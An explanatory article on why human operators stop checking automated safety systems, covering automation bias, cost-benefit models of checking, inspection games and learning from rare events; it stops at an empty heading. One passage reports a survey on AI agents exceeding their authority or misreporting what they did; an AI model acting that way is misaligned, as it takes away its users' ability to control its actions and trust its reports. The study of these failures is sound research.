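# Human over-reliance on automated safety checks: how experience shapes whether operators keep checking

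## What are automated safety checks, and what does it mean to over-rely on them?

An automated safety check is a device or program that screens for danger or error and then warns someone, blocks something or lets it pass. Many of these checks also depend on an operator, a person whose job is to catch what the automation misses. To do this, the operator must spend time or effort verifying cases instead of accepting the automated result. Operators over-rely on a check when they verify less, or accept more, than its actual reliability and the stakes justify. Research on over-reliance began largely with aircraft cockpits and now also covers hospitals, cars and software that acts on a user's behalf.

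In an everyday case from July 2008, birdwatchers at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England, saw a 32-ton truck trying to manoeuvre in a narrow lane. The driver had left Turkey a few days earlier for Gibraltar, the British territory at the southern end of Spain. Roth, Wänke and Erev retell the story from a press report in *Click Or Skip*, an experimental paper on when people bother to check, and put the mistake at 1,600 miles. One click on the "show route" button before he set off would have revealed it, because the map would have shown a line running to England. They infer from where he ended up that he never looked.

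A navigation device plans routes rather than checking safety, and in this case it may have worked perfectly, computing a good route to the wrong place. The case is still relevant because the automation was nearly always right, its output was easy to verify, and nothing that day suggested this trip was the exception. The same slip can happen in a cockpit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, begins with an American Airlines crew descending toward Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá at the top, and the crew picked the top entry out of habit. The aircraft began to turn toward Bogotá and soon afterwards hit a mountain.

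### A check, a person and a rare fault

A car's collision warning sounds when a crash looks likely, but the driver still has to watch the road because the sensors sometimes miss an obstacle. In a hospital, a program marks suspicious areas on a medical image, and a radiologist also reads the image. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, may stop before it runs a command and show an approval prompt asking the user to allow or refuse it. A collision alarm or a mark on a scan is evidence that something is wrong, but an approval prompt often appears for harmless actions too, so the user has to work out from the command itself whether to refuse it.

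Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, five of which show a cancer. It marks four of those five, along with 95 healthy scans. That leaves 901 unmarked scans, only one of which shows a cancer. A radiologist who checks the unmarked scans will typically look at several hundred healthy ones before reaching the cancer the program missed. If the program missed fewer cancers, the radiologist would have to check even more healthy scans to find each one. The operator is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but a good machine makes few of them, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

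### Words for what goes wrong

The radiologist and the marking program will serve to illustrate the field's main terms, several of which overlap.

Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, called over-reliance on it misuse and its neglect or underuse disuse. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how that affects the people who work with it. A radiologist misuses a program when she accepts its verdict where her own reading would have been better. Ignoring marks that would have led her to cancers she overlooked is disuse. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. The invented program above has that flaw, since 95 of its 99 marks are false alarms.

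Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by comparison with a rational decision maker, who uses an aid when doing so raises gains or cuts losses and ignores it when ignoring it does. Misuse is using the aid when ignoring it would be better, disuse is the reverse, and the same radiologist can do both in one morning.

Automation complacency is narrower because it concerns monitoring. The operator watches an automated system less than she should, so she notices its failures late or not at all. In 1981, Earl Wiener described complacency as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". Later work focused on behaviour instead. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions now generally agree on three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than some proper rate, and performance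 failures follow. Our radiologist is complacent if she only glances at unmarked scans that she should search, and misses a cancer as a result.

Automation bias is giving an automated result too much weight. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people accept the program's answer instead of working one out themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an omission error if she misses a tumour because the program didn't mark it. She makes a commission error if she orders a biopsy of harmless tissue because the program marked it, despite evidence against a biopsy in the rest of the image or the patient's history. The bias can also have less obvious effects. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots who received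 a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors. A tumour missed on a scan the software left unmarked fits both descriptions, and researchers have proposed treating the two as expressions of one underlying problem. A commission error is harder to classify as complacency, because the operator has paid attention to the machine, perhaps too much.

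### Alarm and silence

Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes how people respond to a warning from how they respond when there is none. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to perform the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is no alert. A radiologist complies by following up an area the software has marked, and relies on the software by signing off an unmarked scan as normal. Compliance leads to a commission error only when the mark is wrong, and reliance leads to an omission error only when the software has missed an abnormality.

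The terms can be confusing because "reliance" in this narrow sense concerns only how operators respond when there is no alarm, while "over-reliance" in the wide sense covers both accepting too many alarms and trusting the absence of an alarm too often.

In principle, compliance should depend on the share of warnings that are correct (4 in 99 for the invented program), and reliance on the share of silences that are correct (900 in 901). If people worked that way, false alarms would make them slower to act on warnings but would not change what they do when the program is silent.

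Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who kept a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. Some had no help with the gauge. Others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. Over 80 trials with 40 real failures, the alarm-prone version caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone version caught 8 failures and missed 32. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the alarm-prone alert agreed with only 35% of its false alarms, so they were checking the alarms against the gauge. When the alert was silent, they also steered worse than students with the perfect alert, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge even though this version was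 never silent during a failure.

Each group had only about eight students. The alerts were wrong on 40% of trials, and the experimenters had announced the direction of the errors beforehand. Real safety checks fail far less often and without warning. The result is therefore better evidence that the two tendencies are linked than of how strongly they are linked in a cockpit or a clinic.

### Not checking, not seeing, deferring

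Suppose the hospital finds a tumour on an old scan that the program had left unmarked and the radiologist had filed as normal. This is an omission error that could have happened in at least three ways, and the record doesn't show which.

She may not have checked, passing the scan after a glance because it had no mark and the list was long. She may have searched the image properly but failed to see the tumour, because it was faint or because she had stopped expecting to find one there. Or she may have seen a shadow but taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, deferring to the program over her own first impression.

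Writers on over-reliance often treat these failures as one, but they need different remedies. A rule that the radiologist must open every scan and spend a minute on it addresses not checking. It does little when she searches and misses the shadow, and nothing when she sees the shadow but dismisses it. Similarly, a user facing an approval prompt may press "allow" without reading the command, read it without recognising that it deletes the wrong folder, or have a doubt but conclude that the agent probably knows what it is doing. The nearest example in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security flaw, deferring to the system even though he may know enough to act differently. Nobody could tell from the accepted code alone whether he had read it.

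Telling the three apart usually takes evidence about the process. Eye tracking helps to some extent. Merritt and colleagues report a study in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, which suggests they were not checking it. They also describe two failed attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, where operators could hardly avoid looking at it. People can look at a display while attending to another task, so a record of where someone looked does not establish whether they were checking.

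### Why a low rate of checking proves little

Roth and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people look at online licence agreements before accepting them. Whether those people are over-relying on anything depends on how often the agreements contain something harmful, how serious the harm would be, whether a reader would spot it, and how much time and effort reading takes. Checking can also be dangerous. In March 2016, a driver in Corpus Christi, Texas, looked at the GPS on her phone, lost control and crossed into the path of oncoming cars. The crash killed three teenage girls who were in her car.

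Judging whether someone over-relies on a check requires a standard for how much checking the situation called for. Researchers have often inferred complacency from a missed failure or a slow response without such a standard. Merritt and colleagues call the argument that only an error can reveal complacency somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. They describe an alternative that compares how often a person monitors with an optimal rate. By that measure, a radiologist who only glances at unmarked scans is complacent even on days when nothing is missed, and one who searches at the optimal rate is not complacent just because they miss a tumour. Merritt and colleagues add that shifting attention from a highly reliable aid to one's other work may be quite rational.

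Definitions based on outcomes have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance commonly means adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. They treat over-reliance as a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. But someone who keeps accepting the output of a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will eventually accept a wrong output, and may still have had good reason to accept it.

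In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before they answered, a program gave its own verdict, which they knew was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They erred on 27% of the slides where the program was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers treat the larger figure as a measure of misuse and the smaller as a measure of disuse. Yet someone making the best possible use of a 90% accurate program would show a similar gap, because relying on the program when the picture is unclear means making errors when the program is wrong. The gap therefore shows that the program influenced people, but not that they relied on it too much. Better evidence that they misjudged how much to rely on it is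 that the pattern seemed to be the same at every level of accuracy, even though a program that is right 60% of the time deserves much less weight than one that is right 90% of the time. The researchers caution, however, that participants had the accuracy figure only early on, and that reminders after every trial might have changed the result.

Outside a laboratory, operators seldom have such a figure, and how they learn about a risk affects how they treat it. A manual may state that the program misses one cancer in five, and people who decide from such a description tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants. But people who learn from experience, like a radiologist who has only her own cases to go on, tend to act as if the rare event were less likely than it is. Participants in Roth and colleagues' experiments did this when most of them began by checking and then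 largely stopped.

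## How often should an operator check?

Whether the people in Roth and colleagues' experiments stopped too soon depends on what another check would have been worth to them. A check costs something every time and pays back only when there is a fault to find. Let p be the chance that a case contains a fault that got past the automation, d the chance that the person checking finds it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays when

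p × d × L > c

Suppose a program screens an accounts office's incoming invoices for errors. Errors occur in 5% of invoices and the program misses 10% of them, so p is 0.5%. (The share is slightly higher among the invoices the program passes, because the ones it caught are gone.) A clerk can compare an invoice with the delivery note in one minute, and she spots 80% of errors. An error that slips through takes 500 minutes more to resolve, in calls and corrected accounts, than one fixed on the spot. A check therefore saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × 500 = 2 minutes and takes 1, so the clerk should check every invoice.

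It won't feel that way to her, because each check has only a 0.4% chance (0.5% × 0.8) of finding an error, so 249 checks in 250 find nothing. If she did nothing but check all day, she would find an error about once every four hours.

The break-even value of p is c / (d × L), here 1/400 or 0.25%. When nobody knows the loss, the same formula can be solved for L. With p at 0.5%, checking is worthwhile if an error causes a loss of more than 250 minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) applies this method to whole tools. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks is worth having only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

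The quantities c and L are easy to get wrong. c includes the value of whatever the clerk would have done with the minute instead, so it rises when she is busy. The loss L often falls on somebody else. If she bears only a tenth of the trouble an error causes, a check is worth 0.2 minutes to her, and by her own reckoning she should stop checking, though the office would want her to continue. Anyone who claims that she over-relies on the program therefore has to specify whose loss they are counting.

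### When a better program makes stopping correct

Suppose the vendor lowers the program's miss rate and nothing else changes, including the errors in the invoices and the clerk's skill.

| Errors the program misses | p | Average saving from a one-minute check | Best policy | Errors getting through per 10,000 invoices | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 4 minutes | Check all | 20 | 2.0 minutes |
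| 10% | 0.5% | 2 minutes | Check all | 10 | 1.5 minutes |
| 6% | 0.3% | 1.2 minutes | Check all | 6 | 1.3 minutes |
| 4% | 0.2% | 0.8 minutes | Check none | 20 | 1.0 minute |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4 minutes | Check none | 10 | 0.5 minutes |

The clerk should stop checking once the program's miss rate drops below 5%. More errors then get through than before, because nobody is checking the program's work. The office is still better off, because the time it saves outweighs the extra damage. Someone who saw only the errors would wrongly conclude that the clerk had grown careless.

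The clerk's check always takes the same time, but many operators also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, a worker searches an AI-written draft for a defect, and the chance of not yet having found it decays exponentially with time. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q₀), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect, q is the chance that the draft has one, and q₀ is the break-even chance. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a shipped defect means 600 minutes lost, q₀ is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. As long as q is above that level, a worker who knows q and checks for the best length of time lets defects through in about 0.85% of drafts, however bad the drafts are. Better drafts reduce the checking time but not this escape rate. The exact result depends on the exponential curve and on the worker committing to a fixed time. If the worker instead stops at the first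 defect, the escape rate falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as q rises from 2% to 30%.

All of this assumes that the worker knows the error rate, but in practice people act on the rate they believe. On Lijo's figures, when drafts are wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value looks about 12 minutes faster per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This is weak evidence about people, because the test used one model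 with the costs spelled out in its instructions, and people rarely get the costs in writing.

### What a clean record proves

The clerk can only estimate p, the program's true chance of a fault, by checking cases, and a run of clean ones is weaker evidence than it seems. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest fault rate consistent with n clean cases at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n.

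After 100 clean invoices the bound is therefore about 3%, which is twelve times the break-even rate. Lowering it to 0.25% takes about 1,200 clean invoices in a row, each verified so thoroughly that no error could have survived. The clerk's one-minute check misses a fifth of the errors, so she would need about 1,500 invoices in a row that pass it. Invoices that she let through unchecked don't count unless the office can be sure that it would have heard about an error by now.

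When p is 0.5%, the operator should check everything, but she has a 37% chance of finding no errors in 250 checks. If she judges by a handful of remembered cases, as the naive sampler model supposes people do, she will nearly always remember only checks that took time and found nothing.

Lijo reaches the same rule by asking what would justify a worker in stopping the checks. At a break-even rate of 0.85%, the worker would first have to check 352 drafts and find all of them clean. The required number grows in proportion to the possible loss. If the loss in the invoice example were a thousand times larger, the office would need 1.2 million clean cases. Where the loss is a crashed aircraft, no operator will ever collect enough clean cases to justify stopping on that evidence alone. The track record also covers only the kind of case that went into it, so the count starts again when a new supplier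 uses an odd invoice format.

### Checking a random share

If the clerk knew p, and p were the same for every invoice, she would have no reason to check a random third of them. She should check every invoice if each check is worth more than the minute it takes, and none otherwise. Checking a random share becomes useful when p is uncertain or might change.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this into a model of AI users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it. Users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, while accepting an answer unverified gives them a noisier signal with an optimistic bias. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it is a fair description of the clerk's situation, since she doesn't hear about most of the errors she passes until long afterwards.

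Suppose the program now misses 4% of errors and the clerk has rightly stopped checking every invoice. If she still checks a random 5%, then over 10,000 invoices she spends 500 minutes and saves 400, so the office gives up 100 minutes for the information. If the invoice format then changes and the program starts missing 20% of errors, each unchecked invoice loses the office an average of 3 minutes more than a checked one. The 5% sample finds its first error after about 2,500 invoices on average. By then the office has lost some 7,000 minutes, and one error is weak evidence that the rate has changed. A 20% sample finds its first error after about 625 invoices, but it loses four times as much time while the miss rate stays at 4%. Random checking therefore takes little time but is slow to detect a change when faults are rare. Seeded faults, which are harmless and planted on purpose, show much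 sooner whether the clerk is still looking, but they don't measure p.

The clerk has to sample invoices at random for the record to be useful. If she picks the ones that look odd, she will find more errors per minute but learn almost nothing about the rest. Where invoices visibly differ in risk, the best approach under the formula is to check every invoice above break-even and sample those below it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites economic models of when the best audit is random, with odds that depend on the audited party's report. The paper itself proposes a hidden random review of outputs that an auditor has not flagged, so the person in charge can still see the errors the auditor missed.

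Keeping inspection times secret matters when the people being inspected can prepare. Varas et al. observe in *Optimal Dynamic Monitoring* that a restaurant could clean up for an announced inspection and neglect cleaning the rest of the time. They cite evidence that random inspections improved restaurant hygiene.

### When someone reacts to the checking

How often a clerk checks invoices doesn't affect the number of misprints in them, but it matters to a supplier who pads them. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating such an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the weather. The standard model of this situation is the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it with citizens and inspectors. A citizen gains g from an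 undetected violation and pays a penalty if an inspector catches him. An inspector pays k to inspect and earns r for catching a violation.

No fixed choice is stable, because the citizen behaves if the inspector always inspects, which makes inspecting wasteful, and cheats if the inspector never does, which makes inspecting worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both act at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Citizens violate with probability k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the inspector's reward for catching a violation. Inspectors inspect with probability g divided by the penalty, where g is the citizen's gain from violating.

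In the accounts office, if the only errors reaching the clerk are padded invoices, padding settles at the break-even rate. Checking an invoice takes her 1 minute, and checking a padded one saves 0.8 × 500 = 400 minutes on average, so that rate is 1 in 400 invoices. Padding settles there because a padder who can adjust will cheat just often enough that checking is barely worth her time. If padding gains him 50 pounds and being caught costs him 500, she must catch one in ten padded invoices to deter him. She spots only 80% of the padded invoices she checks, so she has to check 12.5% of all invoices.

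If the penalty doubles, the clerk needs to check only 6.25% of invoices, but the padding stays at 1 in 400 because the padding rate depends on her costs, not his. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* summarises laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than predicted. Ishikawa and Fontanari replace the perfectly rational players with people who copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, violations and inspections then rise and fall in cycles. When violations fall below k/r, inspectors stop checking, violations climb, and inspectors start checking again. In smaller simulated populations, chance eventually ends the cycle. Violations tended to disappear when penalties were either heavy or only a little above the gain, and intermediate penalties worked worst.

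An inspector does better if she can commit in advance to a random schedule of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If she can make that commitment, the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain. The accounts office could commit to checking a little over 12.5% of invoices whatever the clerk finds. She would then find no padding, and every check would seem to waste a minute. If the office plugged that record into p × d × L, it would conclude that checking was pointless and stop, and the padding would return.

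### Moray's objection

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is an influential example of inferring complacency from missed failures. Forty people flew a simplified flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

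Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that such a count means little without a standard of optimal monitoring. The accounts clerk, who is right not to check once the program misses only 4% of errors, would catch none of the errors it misses and would look as complacent as possible. The people in the simulator also had other tasks, and each glance at the automated display took attention from steering. Merritt and colleagues report that the automation's reliability made no difference to complacency when participants only had to monitor, as one would expect if people were trading monitoring against their other tasks.

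*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) makes a related economic argument about whole societies. In its model, people who can process only a limited amount of information are unprepared for unlikely situations, especially those where the right action has nothing in common with what works in normal times. On this account, people can be unprepared for a rare failure even when they use their limited attention sensibly. The paper separately examines whether this use of attention is also best for everyone.

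Some researchers have since compared operators' monitoring with a standard, and the results give Moray's position mixed support. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and applies the model to earlier data. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than necessary, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. The model also implies that the best pattern of monitoring doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. This is hard to reconcile with p × d × L, where p falls as reliability rises, and it suggests that the judgement of an operator can depend heavily on the costs the modeller chooses.

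*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this more directly. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. Students had to click to open the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, so the researchers could record which ones they checked. On average, students opened 60% of the necessary readings. Late in the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the necessary readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the false diagnosis.

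This answers part of the objection, because the researchers measured checking before anything went wrong, and less complete checking was associated with the later error. But their standard was complete verification, which is the right amount only if its benefits justify the time and effort. The students had two side tasks to keep up, and nobody estimated how much harm a wrong repair would do. Even so, the 3/n reasoning counts against the students. By the ninth fault they had seen at most nineteen correct diagnoses, including those in training, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. Nineteen correct diagnoses are still consistent with the aid being wrong about 15% of the time. Bahner and colleagues had no standard for how much students should check for faults the aid's alarms missed. They only measured clicks per minute while the aid was silent. Students who had seen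 the aid miss faults in training averaged 19 and the others 14, and neither figure can be called too low. Opening the readings was also not always enough, since a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

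## Why do people stop checking when nothing goes wrong?

The accounts clerk could learn from the vendor how often her program misses an error, or she could find out by handling invoices. The rate would be the same, but she would probably act on it differently depending on how she learned it. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn the odds from outcomes.

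Greg Barron and Ido Erev found an early example in 2003. Their participants repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons and saw what each press paid. One button always paid 3. The other paid 4 on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest, so it paid slightly more on average. Participants chose it on 63% of trials. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described the same gamble in words in 1979, only 20% of people took it.

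Barron and Erev's participants also chose many times, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's chose only once. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) separated the effect of experience from that of repeated choice in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half could try two buttons as often as they liked, free of charge, before making a single choice for real money.

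| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
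| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

Choosing between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 is much like deciding whether to check, because a person can accept a small loss every time or avoid it and risk a large one. Most students accepted the certain loss when they were shown the odds, but most took the risk after trying the buttons. In two of the six problems, experience led more students to the better option, so it did not make them worse at choosing in general. In all six, it led them to choose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Each percentage comes from only 25 people, and the difference in the second row could be chance.

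Part of the explanation is that the students typically stopped after about 15 presses, or seven per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often.

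Small samples also tend to underrepresent rare events. If 1,000 people each take 20 draws from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw, about 392 of them will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it more than the expected two times. Most people who misjudge the risk will therefore underestimate it.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that this might be the full explanation, and that the students weighed what they had seen in the ordinary way but had seen too little. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews attempts to settle the question. When researchers made people draw 50 or 100 times, the gap shrank but did not vanish. Giving one group a written summary of exactly what another group had sampled closed the gap in one study, but in another it did so only for small samples. Hertwig and Erev also cite experiments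 in which people see the payoffs of both buttons after every choice. After a hundred trials, when nobody could have missed the rare events through lack of data, those events still had too little influence on people's choices.

Both explanations matter for operators. A clerk can stop checking without being biased if her checks have never found an error. But she may also stop after finding several, and in that case more data alone would not keep her checking.

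### Check or continue

Roth and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens when one of the buttons is a check. They had 48 people, mainly students, play three problems for 100 trials each. On every trial, participants chose between two buttons, "Check" and "Continue", with no information about what each button paid or how often. After each choice, they saw the payoff they had received and the payoff the other button would have given.

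Study 1 imitated an online rental contract that occasionally contains a hidden charge. Continuing without a check earned 2 points on 90% of trials and lost 11 on the rest. Checking took away 1 point but cancelled the charge, so it earned 1 point on the ordinary trials and lost 1 on the others. On average, checking earned 0.8 points and continuing earned 0.7. A person who knew the odds and wanted the most points would have checked every time, even though continuing earned more on nine trials in ten.

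The share of participants who checked fell from 71% on the first trial to 54% on the second and 23% on the third. Before that third trial, about 81% of participants would have had two trials in which nothing went wrong, and the feedback had shown them twice that a check lost them a point.

Participants checked 41% of the time over all 100 trials, so the checking rate must have recovered after the third trial as people began to experience losses. Roth and colleagues suggest that the first check may have satisfied people's curiosity about the button, or that people carried over a habit from situations where one check is enough. They also note a similar quick reversal in choices between fully described gambles, which would make the reversal a general feature of learning from feedback.

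Their other two problems reversed the odds, so that checking was usually the better choice but worse on average. Study 2 represents a driver who hears a text message arrive. Looking at the phone satisfies her curiosity nearly every time but very occasionally causes a crash or a fine. Study 3 represents a traveller who finds what looks like an excellent hotel deal and may lose it by shopping around.

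| Problem | Continuing pays (90% / 10%) | Checking pays (90% / 10%) | Better on average | First-trial checking | Checking over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: contract | +2 / −11 | +1 / −1 | Checking | 71% | 41% |
| Study 2: phone while driving | 0 / 0 | +1 / −10 | Continuing | 73% | 64% |
| Study 3: hotel deal | +1 / +11 | +2 / +1 | Continuing | 75% | 64% |

In all three problems, participants leaned towards whichever button was better most of the time. A general dislike of checking cannot explain the results, because people checked too little in the contract problem but too much in the other two. A general taste for risk cannot explain them either. Participants leaned towards the option with the occasional large loss in the contract and driving problems, but in the hotel problem they leaned towards the steady payoff rather than the occasional large gain.

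### The naive sampler

Roth and colleagues predicted these rates with the naive sampler, a model that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had fitted to earlier choice experiments. On the first trial the model chooses at random. On each later trial it works like this:

1. Pick a sample size k at random from 1 to K. Erev and Roth had estimated K as 9.
2. Recall k past trials at random. The same trial can come up more than once.
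3. Add up what checking would have paid on those trials, and what continuing would have paid.
4. Choose the option with the higher total.

Suppose a participant in the contract problem recalls five trials, none with a hidden charge. Continuing would have earned 10 points and checking 5, so she continues. If one of the five had a charge, continuing would have lost 3 points overall and checking would have gained 3, so she checks. The same holds for every sample size up to nine. With one charge in nine trials, checking would have earned 7 points and continuing 5.

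She therefore checks exactly when her sample contains at least one charge. After a long history, the chance that k recalled trials contain no charge is 0.9ᵏ. Each sample size from 1 to 9 is equally likely, so

checking rate = 1 − (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) / 9 ≈ 39%

Roth and colleagues' simulation of 100 trials gave 34%. This should be lower than the long-run figure, because early in the session many participants have few or no charges to recall. For the driving and hotel problems, the simulation gave 64%, and participants checked 64.4% and 63.9% of the time, respectively.

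The model fits the contract problem less well. Participants checked 7 percentage points more often than the simulation predicted, and the gap was larger at the start. On the second trial, there is only one past trial to recall, so the model predicts checking only if that trial had a charge. This gives a rate of 10%, but 54% of participants checked. Two trials are too few to explain a gap of 7 points over a hundred trials, so something else kept participants checking a little more often than predicted, perhaps the word "Check" itself.

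The size of the rare loss has little effect on checking in this model. If the hidden charge were 1,100 points instead of 11, a sample containing one charge would still favour checking, a sample without one would still favour continuing, and the long-run rate would stay at 39%. The rate depends on how often checking turns out to be the better choice. This fits the fourth study in the paper, where a frequent small bonus for checking increased it more than reducing its cost did.

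It also implies that people will fall further short of the best policy as faults become rarer. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives a formula for how large a sample can be and still usually miss a rare event. If the event has probability p, most samples of size k will not contain it as long as

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

The limit is 6 trials at 10%, 13 at 5%, and 172 for the accounts clerk, whose checks each have a 0.4% chance of finding an error. If each check took her one minute and was worth two, and she recalled between one and nine invoices at a time, she would check about 2% of invoices.

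That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments faced an event nearly that rare. But it shows how someone could have good information and still use it poorly. The model assumes only that people habitually consult a few cases at a time, not that they have false beliefs about the program or bad intentions.

### What a skipped check never teaches

In the contract problem, participants who skipped a check on a bad trial still learned that checking would have saved them 10 points. Few operators get this feedback. The clerk finds out whether an invoice was wrong if she checks it and doesn't miss the error, but if she skips the check, she can't tell a good invoice from a bad one. If the error surfaces months later in a supplier's complaint, the complaint may go to someone else.

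Suppose a hundred clerks check every invoice, as they should, but each stops for good after fifty checks if none has found an error. If each check has a 0.4% chance of finding one, about 82 clerks will find nothing and stop. Their own work will then give them hardly any reason to start again, so they will stay too trusting. A clerk who finds two errors in her first week and decides that the program is hopeless is also wrong, but she keeps checking, and the next few hundred clean invoices will change her mind.

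Jerker Denrell and James March described the opposite of this pattern, which they called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, so it cannot learn that some stoves are cold. Similarly, people who have a bad early experience with something risky avoid it, so they never get evidence that could correct their low opinion of it. Hertwig and Erev report that people choosing between a safe and a risky button choose the safe one more often when they see only the payoff of the button they pressed than when they see both payoffs. They suggest the hot stove effect as a possible reason.

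In such experiments, people who press the safe button learn nothing about the risky one, so they stay cautious. The clerk's safe choice is to check, and checking is also how she learns. When she takes the risk of skipping a check, she learns very little, so she keeps skipping.

People can keep trusting a faulty check when they don't see the damage it lets through. A driver whose collision warning fails to sound will usually find out within seconds, but a radiologist who signs off an unmarked scan may never hear about the tumour. Users of AI agents seem to be closer to the radiologist. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about unwanted ways an agent might carry out a task, such as exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. The failures that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.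 People who thought a failure was plausible but had never experienced it also rated it as less noticeable than people who had experienced it. The researchers did not measure how often users actually missed failures, but if the ratings are roughly right, users are least likely to learn from the worst ones.

The trap and the naive sampler are separate causes, and either can reduce checking on its own. Participants in the contract problem checked too little even with full feedback, so the trap cannot explain their behaviour. A clerk with a perfect memory could still fall into the trap, because she would never see the cases that would show her mistake.

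### Boredom, effort and overconfidence

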